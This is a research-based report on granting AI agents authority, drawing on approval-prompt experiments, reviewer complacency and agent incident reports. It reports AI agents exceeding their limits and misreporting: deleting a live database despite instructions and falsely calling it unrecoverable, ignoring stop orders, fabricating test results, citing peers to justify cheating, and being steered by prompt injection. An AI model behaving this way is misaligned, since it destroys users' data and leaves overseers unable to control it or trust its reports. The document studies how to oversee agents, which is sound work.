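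Many places license new drivers in stages. A learner drives with a supervisor, then alone with restrictions, often on driving at night or with young passengers, and later without restrictions. Evaluations have generally found fewer crashes among the youngest drivers under these schemes, although this is partly because they drive less.

Graduated licensing can prevent crashes even if it is poor at identifying good drivers, because it keeps beginners out of the most dangerous situations. A $50 refund limit on an agent works the same way. The driving results therefore support limiting exposure early on more than they support the idea that a clean early record predicts safe conduct later. Medical entrustment relies more on judging the individual, and its benefit to patients is harder to isolate because supervision, teaching and experience all change together.

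The comparison with people fails in several ways for software agents. A hospital that entrusts a procedure to one trainee risks that trainee's mistakes, but a company that promotes an agent may promote a thousand copies at once, all with the same weakness. The company should first extend the new authority to a small share of the work, and set one spending limit for all the copies combined.

Trainees also remain the same people, whereas a developer can replace an agent's model overnight. But the shop can rerun old cases with the agent after an update, which a hospital can't do with a doctor.

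Finally, as Shajari points out, organisations trust employees with authority partly because employees have professional duties and could lose their jobs, reputations or liberty. An agent has no career to protect. A doctor allowed to operate alone may still decide she is too tired tonight, but the shop can't count on similar restraint from an agent, so it has to write down more of the limits and enforce them outside the agent.

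### Who should authorise a promotion?

The agent should never authorise its own promotion, and whoever authorises it should answer for any resulting losses. In the shop, the manager responsible for the refund budget could approve a move from writing drafts to issuing small refunds. Authority over the bank details needs a second signature from someone who gains nothing from the saved labour, such as the accountant. The authorisation should state the permitted actions, their limits, the evidence for the promotion, the version of the agent that produced that evidence, and the date the permission ends.

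An agent's good record should have limited influence, even on the person who approves its authority. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, separate an agent's current authority from a fixed ceiling that only a new grant from the user can raise. Below the ceiling, authority can shrink at any time and can grow when the agreed evidence is there. They reason that a record of success is evidence of competence but doesn't establish that the agent will resist manipulation. The agent may also have produced much of that record itself, in the same session in which it would benefit from more authority.

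The shop's owner could set a ceiling of $500 per refund and let the manager move the agent's limit anywhere between $50 and $500. Going above $500 would need a new decision by the owner, however good the agent's record, preferably based on evidence the agent couldn't have influenced, such as an outside test with fraudulent requests. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed the ceiling if the software that enforces it sees every relevant action, describes the effects correctly and is beyond the agent's control. They have not measured how well this works in practice, and enforcing a ceiling that is too high would still give no protection.

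Many more people should be able to demote an agent than to promote it. Any employee who sees the agent do something alarming should be able to stop it without first proving that it is faulty. The person who restores the agent's authority should not be its main advocate.

### What should trigger a fresh review?

Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make an earlier permission out of date. The table applies them to the shop.

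| What changes | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The model, instructions or memory | The developer replaces the model | Rerun saved and fake complaints before the agent keeps its authority |
| Tools or access | The agent gets a login for supplier accounts | Start the new tool at the lowest stage |
| Delegation | The agent begins passing disputes to a second agent | Give the second agent only what its task needs |
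| The phase of the work | The agent moves from drafting emails to sending them | Require separate permission to send |
| The content it relies on | Text from a complaint enters the agent's lasting memory | Trace the source and review large payments |
| The safeguards | Someone switches off the payment log | Stop payments until a person restores it |

The fourth row is easy to miss because the agent may not have changed. A coding agent with permission to edit and test a program may go on to release it to customers, using the same model and tools but with far greater consequences.

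Not every small change needs a review. Zhang and Zhang suggest listing in advance which changes leave a permission in force, so that correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions doesn't stop the shop's refunds. Software can also run some reviews. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would rerun a fixed set of tests after a change such as a model upgrade and automatically demote the agent if the results passed a limit. The shop should also review the agent's permissions after a severe error, a near miss or a new kind of fraud, even if nothing on the list has changed.

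At the highest level of autonomy in Malik's system, an agent can refine its own procedures based on results. Each change would trigger the rule in the table's first row again. The shop could let its agent propose such changes and keep running the old version until someone has tested the new one.

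## How well does human approval catch bad actions?

An approval prompt works only if the person answering it notices when something is wrong. The online shop's calculations were based on the assumption that an employee stops 80% of the harmful actions she reviews, but people stopped 13.6% in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage. 143 testers (14%) refused. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

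Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's detection rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation for the drop, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with. The early rate may be more worrying than the drop, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands. Showing them fewer prompts would not have made them good reviewers.

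People also added very little to the classifier. It let 116 commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. Putting a tester behind the classifier would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The test has several limits. Anthropic sells the product that did well in it. The testers were not working on their own code, and some may have thought nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. An engineer about to change her own company's database would probably look harder. But people also tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so the rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

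The 89% is also less certain than 1,053 trials would suggest, because Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If it used only ten, a classifier that always missed one of them would score about 90%, and we would not know how it would handle other commands. The experiment also tested only single commands, not whether people notice a bad plan, a flaw in finished work, or a series of individually harmless steps that adds up to something harmful.

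Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work where serious harm was possible. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

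Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic infers that many users click reflexively. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of prompts. The experiment is much better evidence, and it is consistent with the survey in which 64% of developers said they often approved some type of action without close review.

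Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People evidently push back when asked about something they understand and care about. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% does not measure how often users catch dangerous steps.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, accepted that constantly asking people for confirmation does not keep them safe. He pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and asked for more independent verification of Anthropic's claims about resisting prompt injection.

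### Independent tests

Two smaller studies by other researchers found much higher detection rates. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the prompt and judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests stopped | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
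|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

One of their examples shows why the extra information helps. A user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient and file name look fine, but the file contains raw invoices. A reviewer can see the problem only if she knows how the agent built the file.

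The gap between the plain prompt and the best one is probably real, though only 20 people used each version. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 such requests with each of those two versions. People who were given more information also took about twice as long and turned down a few more legitimate requests.

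The study of everyday assistants, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved every action themselves blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. Some of the actions they allowed were fairly innocent, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 allowed. But 12 of the 34 also let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet.

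In another group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions by itself and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven excessive ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, so cutting the number of prompts by almost half did not make them more careful. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter much.

The detection rates probably differ so widely because the tasks differed. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. In the other two studies, people only reviewed requests, and a large share of those requests deserved refusal. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers may behave differently when violations are rare. A rate near Anthropic's seems more realistic for a busy programmer, while an attentive person with good information and few distractions may be able to catch 60% to 75% of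 bad actions.

The shop's $10 review of a change to bank details would still be worthwhile if it caught 13.6% of bad changes, and it would break even at 5%. But $10 pays for about ten minutes of an employee's time, and someone who spends ten minutes on a request should notice more than someone who clicks through it.

### Do reviewers become less careful over time?

Automation researchers use "complacency" for people's tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works, and "automation bias" for accepting a machine's suggestion even though it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues connect both to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared when they need to take over.

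The longest record of this for AI agents comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The data cover 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a program) by coding agents, with 11,429 reviews in all over seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The rise was smaller between the first and second halves of their reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

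Reviewers' comments on specific lines of code also fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The median time between a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that is probably time spent waiting in a queue.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Reviewers learned from experience that the agents' code was good, and sensibly relaxed.
- Reviewers had a growing backlog, which delayed their decisions and ended in more approvals.
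- Reviewers fell into the habit of approving and inspected the code less.

They favour habit as the explanation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. The pull requests had not become smaller. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general either, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Approval of the agents' code also rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date. If better agents were the cause, it should have followed the date more closely.

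Better agents would explain the drop in comments about as well as habit does, because good code gives a reviewer less to comment on. All four of the main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues have no measure of the quality of the agents' code. The effects of experience and calendar date are also hard to separate, because both increase with every review a person does, and half of the reviewers did 17 reviews or fewer. Even in the last tenth, fewer than half of reviews ended in approval, far below the 97% approval rate for prompts. Settling the question would require counting the defects that later turned up in code reviewers had approved.

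Less checking is not always a mistake. If an agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% while the share of errors its reviewer catches drops from 80% to 40%, uncaught errors fall from 0.2% to 0.06% of all actions. If the error rate stays at 1% but the reviewer still catches only 40%, uncaught errors triple to 0.6%. The approval rate could rise in both cases, so an adopter has to measure errors as well as approvals.

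### Why more prompts can mean less safety

Suppose an agent takes several hundred actions in a day, five of them harmful. If it asks for approval five times and four of those requests are for harmful actions, a fresh reviewer who stops 80% of the harmful actions she sees will stop 3.2 on average. If it asks 500 times, the requests cover all five harmful actions, but the reviewer is approving by habit and stops only 5% of them, or 0.25 on average. She would have to stop 64% of them to do as well as she did with five requests.

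The number of harmful actions that human approval stops equals the number covered by prompts multiplied by the detection rate, which is the fraction of those that reviewers catch. Adding prompts therefore stops more harmful actions only if the number covered grows by a larger factor than the detection rate falls.

This invented example favors the short list because four of its five prompts are for harmful actions, and software that could select so well could simply block them. But the short list can still stop more harmful actions even if the reviewer catches far fewer of those she sees. If the fresh reviewer stops only 17%, Anthropic's figure for early in a session, she still stops 0.68 harmful actions on average. At these rates, fewer prompts are better as long as they cover at least 30% of the harmful actions. Below that, asking about everything would be safer, even with a tired reviewer.

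In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026), Turan simulated this trade-off with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Software gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was fully reliable up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity. Each further review lowered its reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

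| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing every action was worse in each case, but Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Real reviewers are not perfect when fresh, and they recover overnight. The safest setting still sent about two-thirds of the actions to a person, because the software was bad at identifying which of these difficult actions were dangerous. The simulation therefore supports asking for approval less often, but not rarely, unless the filter is much better.

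Choosing which approval prompts to drop also involves a judgement about risk. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had auto-approved the action, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may name a script without showing what the script will do. Most products still show only the bare command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

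### What could replace approval of every action?

A person could approve a plan instead of each step. The shop's agent might propose to refund twelve customers whose parcels were on a stolen van, for a total of $960. An employee can check twelve names and a total far more carefully than she can check twelve prompts over an afternoon. However, the agent may then depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Approving a plan is therefore much safer if the payment system enforces it and refuses a thirteenth refund.

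Automated checks have the best measured detection rates, but they still miss some bad actions. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Anthropic called replacing manual approval with the classifier "arguably a regression" for people who review each action carefully.

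Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor, which tracks where each file came from and compares the result with the user's instructions. It flagged 89% of 120 prepared violations. When the software blocked whatever the monitor flagged or could not assess, one agent carried out unsafe actions in six of 120 hostile test runs instead of 52. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. The monitor did worse when its records were incomplete, as they often would be in a company with many separate systems.

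Auto mode's resistance to attackers is also uncertain. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it against prompt injection, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. These were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If only the scenarios count as independent tests, the method used earlier for clean records gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 4% rather than 0.4%. A weakness in a classifier would also affect every customer at once.

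Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. Salerno and colleagues would add whether the action can be undone. Both proposals would give the reviewer fewer prompts and a reason to read each one.

Planting errors is the most direct way to find out whether review works, though it does not replace review. If the shop inserts 20 wrong refund drafts in a month and the employee catches 16, her measured detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. With 100 planted drafts over five months, the same rate would have an interval of about 71% to 87%. The shop has to make sure that approving a planted draft does not issue a refund. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn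 that this is workplace surveillance, and that a manager could turn it into a performance target.

Rotating reviewers is cheaper, but there is less evidence that it works. Yu and colleagues recommend it, along with a second review of any long run of approvals by one person. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the work without AI, so that they keep the skill to judge it. Neither group tested these measures. In Anthropic's experiment, replacing a tester with a fresh one would have restored the detection rate to about 17% at best, so rotation cannot make up for a prompt that people don't understand.

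Interrupting an agent works when harm builds up slowly. If the shop's agent pays a wrong $80 refund every minute and an employee stops it after ten minutes, the shop loses $800. Interruption is no use against a single change of bank details, which is over in a second. The means of interruption also has to work without the agent's cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes how an agent began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and did not stop when she told it to.

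The shop could sensibly combine automated checks on every refund, a person's approval for bank details and unusual cases, planted errors to test that person, and a switch that freezes all payments.

### Should rules require approval of every action?

Anthropic, which opposes rules of this kind, argued in August that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and that many people respond by avoiding the prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. If detection rates in real work are anywhere near 13.6%, a legal duty to approve every action would make people click through many prompts without improving safety much.

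Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, although these customers may have differed from the rest in other ways. The argument may still be right, but someone without that interest should repeat the experiment.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with part of this argument, though they do not answer it directly. They accept that constant prompts wear people out, and they want to save reviewers' attention for decisions that need judgement. But they object to designs in which a person gives instructions at the start and then waits for the agent to ask for help, a pattern they see in Anthropic's guidance. Someone who has not been following the work may not understand the situation when the agent asks, and over months may also lose the skill to judge it.

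They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to sound confident. Users would then approve the agents' reports more readily but find them harder to judge.

The disagreement is mostly about whether a person who rarely checks an agent's actions can still intervene competently. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this. It compared people with a classifier on single commands and did not follow auto mode's users to see whether they noticed trouble later. Mitchell and colleagues cite much research on fading skills, but a lot of it comes from other uses of AI and older kinds of automation. Both sides could be right, since approving every command may be a poor safeguard and removing the prompts may leave people worse at handling the few difficult cases that still reach them.

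Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, but European law does not generally require human approval. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and intervene. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much.

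The last of these is the hardest to satisfy, since a warning in a training course does not keep people alert. A company whose agent screens job applicants could plant plainly mistaken rejections among the real ones and count how many its recruiters overturn. If they overturn one in seven, they are rarely using their power to override the agent when they should.

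## Why are rare, severe failures underweighted?

People who use an agent every day soon learn its common mistakes. They learn much less about a failure that happens once in a thousand actions, because most of them could go months without seeing one. Psychologists have studied how people judge such rare risks by giving them simple gambles.

### Learning the odds from experience

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of options. Half of the students read a description of the possible outcomes and their odds. The other half saw two buttons and could press each one as often as they liked to see what it paid before making a single choice for real money.

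In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned them by trying the buttons. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. People who learn odds from their own trials tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are.

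Most students hadn't pressed the buttons often enough to learn much about the rare outcome. The median student pressed the two buttons 15 times in total. Someone who tries this gamble seven times, about half that total, has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. All 12 students who saw the loss less often than its odds implied went on to gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Recent results also influenced people more than earlier ones did, and a few recent results are unlikely to include a rare loss.

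The finding has held up fairly well. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap averaged about 10 percentage points on the simpler of the review's two measures. It was about 20 points when one option was certain, and on the simpler measure it nearly disappeared when both options were risky. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when people had seen the rare outcome about as often as its odds implied.

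Deciding whether to review an agent's action resembles the problems with the larger gap, because a review always takes a little time, while skipping it usually does no harm but occasionally does a great deal. In problems of this type, Wulff and colleagues also found that the gap grew as the rare outcome became rarer. However, these were laboratory gambles for small sums, and the participants knew nothing about the odds beforehand, whereas an adopter may have read warnings or heard about other people's losses.

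Warnings may not help for long. In experiments with repeated choices, people knew the odds and at first preferred a certain loss of 1 to a one-in-twenty chance of losing 20. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they preferred the gamble. Someone who reads a warning about auto-approve may likewise stop giving it much weight within a few days.

### One failure in a thousand actions

Suppose an agent causes a serious failure once in every 1,000 actions, and 1,000 people each let it take 300 actions. Each person has about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of seeing no failure.

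| Failures in a user's 300 actions | Users out of 1,000 | Failure rate in that user's own record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 741 | Zero |
| One | 222 | 1 in 300 |
| Two or more | 37 | At least 1 in 150 |

Together these users see about 300 failures, but nearly three-quarters of them never see one. The true rate implies 0.3 failures per user, so no individual's record can match it. A run of 300 actions without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 1%, but few people think about their own experience this way.

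If each failure costs $2,000, the average loss is $2 per action. A review that costs $1 and stops 80% of failures prevents $1.60 of loss, so it is worthwhile. But 741 of the 1,000 users would each pay $300 for reviews and have no failures to stop. From their own records, these users would reasonably conclude that they had wasted the money.

The same arithmetic applies to managers. If an agent is likely to cause a disaster about once in ten years, a manager who holds her post for three years has about a 74% chance of leaving before it happens. Her successor may inherit the agent's permissions and have to deal with the loss.

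Most users have no failures to learn from, so more care by each of them would not solve this, but pooling their records would help. A company with 1,000 users could keep one log of every failure and near miss, and show each user the combined rate alongside their own. A small shop can't do this alone, so it depends on its supplier or an industry body to publish failure figures, including the number of agent actions they are based on.

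### How shortcuts become normal

People also get used to warning signs when they see many of them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her work on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how they added heat-resistant putty and NASA came to accept the problem because the shuttle kept returning.

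In *System Effects*, Vaughan compares *Challenger* with *Columbia*, the shuttle lost in 2003 after a piece of foam struck it. She found that in both cases the warnings were hard to interpret at the time. Some were mixed, because a damaged flight would be followed by an undamaged one and the engineers thought they had fixed the fault. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became so frequent that people took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as expected.

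The online shop could go through all of this with its agent. Suppose the agent pays a customer twice, and an employee rewrites its instructions. After three weeks without another double payment, she concludes that the rewrite worked. The next one happens during an outage at the courier, so she blames the outage. By the summer, double payments happen every week and the shop treats them as routine, though nobody ever decided they were acceptable. Customers usually send the money back, and new staff learn that recovering it is part of the job.

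NASA held a formal review before each flight, but Vaughan explains that the reviewers relied on the project engineers for information, so they ended up endorsing the engineers' view. The shop has a similar weakness if the accountant who must countersign a promotion sees only the manager's summary. She should be able to choose for herself some of the agent's transactions to examine.

Near misses are useful evidence because they are more common than losses. Suppose the agent puts a wrong account number on four of 400 payments, and the bank catches nine in ten such errors. There is a 66% chance that the bank catches all four and the shop loses nothing. In that case, a shop that counts only losses will record no failures in 400 payments, but if it counts near misses, it will find a 1% error rate and see that only the bank's check prevented a loss.

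*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published by Willison in December 2025, discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Rehberger argued that companies increasingly let unreliable model output trigger consequential actions and, because this usually goes well, drop human oversight on the grounds that "it worked last time". His concern is strongest where attackers are involved. A year without a successful attack may mean that the defences are good, or that nobody has seriously tried.

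*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is about the companies that build AI, but one of its cases closely resembles staged delegation. Boeing's MCAS software, which could push down the nose of a 737 MAX, began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing expanded its authority and made it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor data led the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't override it before the aircraft crashed. An adopter who approves each new permission separately could make the same mistake, so someone should periodically review everything the agent can do.

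All three cases that Barkett and colleagues study ended in disaster, so we can't use them to estimate how often organisations relax a rule without harm. Relaxing checks is sometimes right, and an agent with a good record should get more authority. Whether the change counts as drift depends on whether the shop decided in advance what evidence would justify it. If the shop wrote down that routine review would end after 300 checked refunds with no errors, it is following a rule when it stops. But if the employee stopped checking in a busy week and nobody objected, the shop has drifted, even though routine review ends in both cases.

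Agents can also learn from one another to describe cheating as accepted practice. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) examined how agents justified cheating on their tasks. After another agent had posted a message in favour of cheating, 13.7% of the agents that cheated described what they did as normal or common practice, compared with 3.4% when the other agent stayed silent. One told the user it was following "the team's established practice", which it had learned from the other agent's message. These percentages cover only agents that cheated, so they don't measure whether the message caused more cheating. The finding still gives reviewers a reason to ask who established a practice when an agent cites one.

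### What 290 reports reveal about lost files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the most detailed picture of what agents destroy, based on 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 covering 13 products. Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a flaw without demonstrated harm.

Of the 207 reports of harm or attacks, 44% involved agents overwriting or corrupting files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent wiped a drive because it misplaced the quotation marks in a command. Another tried to delete a file named "~", which is also the symbol for a user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead.

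Where the reports said whether the user could recover, 40% of cases involved total or partial permanent loss, 31% were easy to repair, and the rest took considerable effort. Coding agents' work is therefore not always reversible. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file only if she saved one, and agents have destroyed personal documents with no backup and work that people hadn't yet saved to the project's history.

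Besides auto-approve and uninformative prompts, overly strict settings can contribute to such losses. One person turned off delete protection so an agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The 158 confirmed cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many actions the agents took or how many failures went unreported. They would represent 1,580 incidents if people reported one in ten, or 158,000 if people reported one in a thousand. People are more likely to write about a wiped drive than a damaged settings file, so the reports probably make the typical failure look worse than it is. Most reports came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, so the sample leaves out many other users.

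We can't tell from the reports how dangerous auto-approve is either. It contributed to 28% of the reported incidents, and by Anthropic's count, users started 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed. These similar percentages don't show that bypassing the checks is harmless, because the reports cover many products over two years, and people who bypass the checks may do so mostly in test environments where little can go wrong. A fair comparison would need the number of similar tasks done in each mode.

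Reports like these still show what can happen. A shop that has never lost a file can learn from them that its backups need to be somewhere the agent can't reach. That precaution costs a few dollars a month, so the shop doesn't need a failure rate to justify it.

The best-known loss of this kind at an adopter happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

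Lemkin's instruction had no effect because nothing in the software enforced it. Masad promised a separation, which would protect the live data even if an agent ignored its instructions. Lemkin got his data back, so a count of permanent losses would leave this case out. An adopter deciding how much authority to give an agent should still treat the case as a severe failure, because the recovery depended on a working backup.

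### Damage that nobody notices

Some damage is harder to notice than a deleted database because the finished work still looks perfect. Suppose the shop's agent settles a complaint correctly but attaches a file with fifty other customers' addresses to its reply. The customer gets her refund and the complaint closes on time. The employee who checks refunds sees nothing wrong, and the fifty people may never find out that their addresses were shared.

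Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that covered whether users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since people can't report what they haven't noticed. Security researchers supplied the cases that users remained unaware of, which typically involved stolen passwords or other credentials.

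The agent's own account often doesn't reveal the harm. In cases where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, gave a false account (such as made-up test results) in 11%, and acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%.

An agent can do damage without exceeding its permissions. In 50 of the 290 reports, the agent went beyond the task. For example, a user asked for a file in one project, and the agent searched the entire home folder. If that folder contained tax records or passwords, the agent may have read them and sent them to the provider's servers as part of the conversation. A user who gets the right file has no reason to check what else the agent read.

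Prompt injection can make an agent do this on an attacker's behalf. It was a factor in 21 of the reports, where the hidden instructions came from sources such as web pages and project files. An attacker who wants to steal data has good reason to let the agent finish its normal work, because a failed task would attract attention.

Unnoticed failures make a user's experience even more misleading. In the earlier example, an agent that failed on average once in 1,000 actions had a 74% chance of completing 300 actions without a failure. If the user notices only a quarter of failures, the chance that she sees none in those 300 actions is 93%.

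One remedy is to record what an agent's actions change. YoloFS, a filesystem built by the researchers who collected the 290 reports, holds back an agent's changes until a person accepts them. After each command, it shows the agent which files changed and lets the agent undo the changes. The researchers tested it on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code asked the user before proceeding in one task and let the damage happen in the other ten. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks.

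In the remaining three, Claude Code took the damage for a normal part of the job. For example, it saw that a script had deleted the source folder but assumed the script was supposed to do that. A person still had to decide what to do with the changes, but someone in a hurry might make the same assumption. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out more than it would among thousands of files.

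Undoing changes doesn't help once an agent or an attacker has read a secret such as a password. YoloFS therefore asks for permission before an agent reads sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, it needed an average of 0.4 decisions from the user per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with a similar success rate. YoloFS covers only files on the user's computer, so it would not stop the shop's agent from emailing those fifty addresses. The shop would need a separate check on outgoing messages. It could also add a fake customer to its records, with an email address it monitors, and investigate any message sent there.

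### The opposite mistake

People can also give a failure too much weight. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, and paid them based on accuracy. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

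Later work has qualified the finding. The same three researchers found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The results are compatible if people trust a system until they see it make a mistake. None of these experiments involved agents that act, so they offer only suggestive evidence about delegating to AI agents.

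Small samples can produce both errors. In the table above, 741 users saw no failures and would underestimate the risk. The 222 who saw one would put the rate at 1 in 300, more than three times the true rate. They may give that failure even more weight if it was recent. Two people could disagree strongly about the same agent because one of them happened to see a failure.

People are more likely to underweight a failure when it is rare or hard to see, when someone else bears the loss, or when reviewing the agent's work is a daily annoyance. They are more likely to overreact soon after a visible mistake, especially a foolish one that no employee would make, or when they can easily go back to doing the work themselves. A company may therefore stop using an agent that addresses a customer by the wrong name but keep using one that sends customer data to the wrong place without anyone noticing.

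Overreacting to a failure can also waste money. If the shop's agent gets 0.5% of its $80 refunds wrong, the owner should expect about five wrong refunds in every 1,000. If she sees one and orders a review of every refund, then at the earlier figures she would spend $1,500 a month to prevent $320 in losses. Before ordering the review, she should check how often her employees made the same mistake.

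A single failure can still be a good reason to withdraw authority if it was supposed to be extremely rare. Suppose the shop thinks its agent is equally likely to misdirect one supplier payment in 1,000 or one in 100,000. If one of the first 300 payments goes astray, the higher rate becomes about 99% likely. Before each promotion, the owner should therefore write down how many failures of each kind she expects in the first few months. She could then let the agent keep working after an expected five wrong refunds in a month, but stop it if even one supplier payment went to a thief's account.

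## Which gradual harms are left out of the decision?

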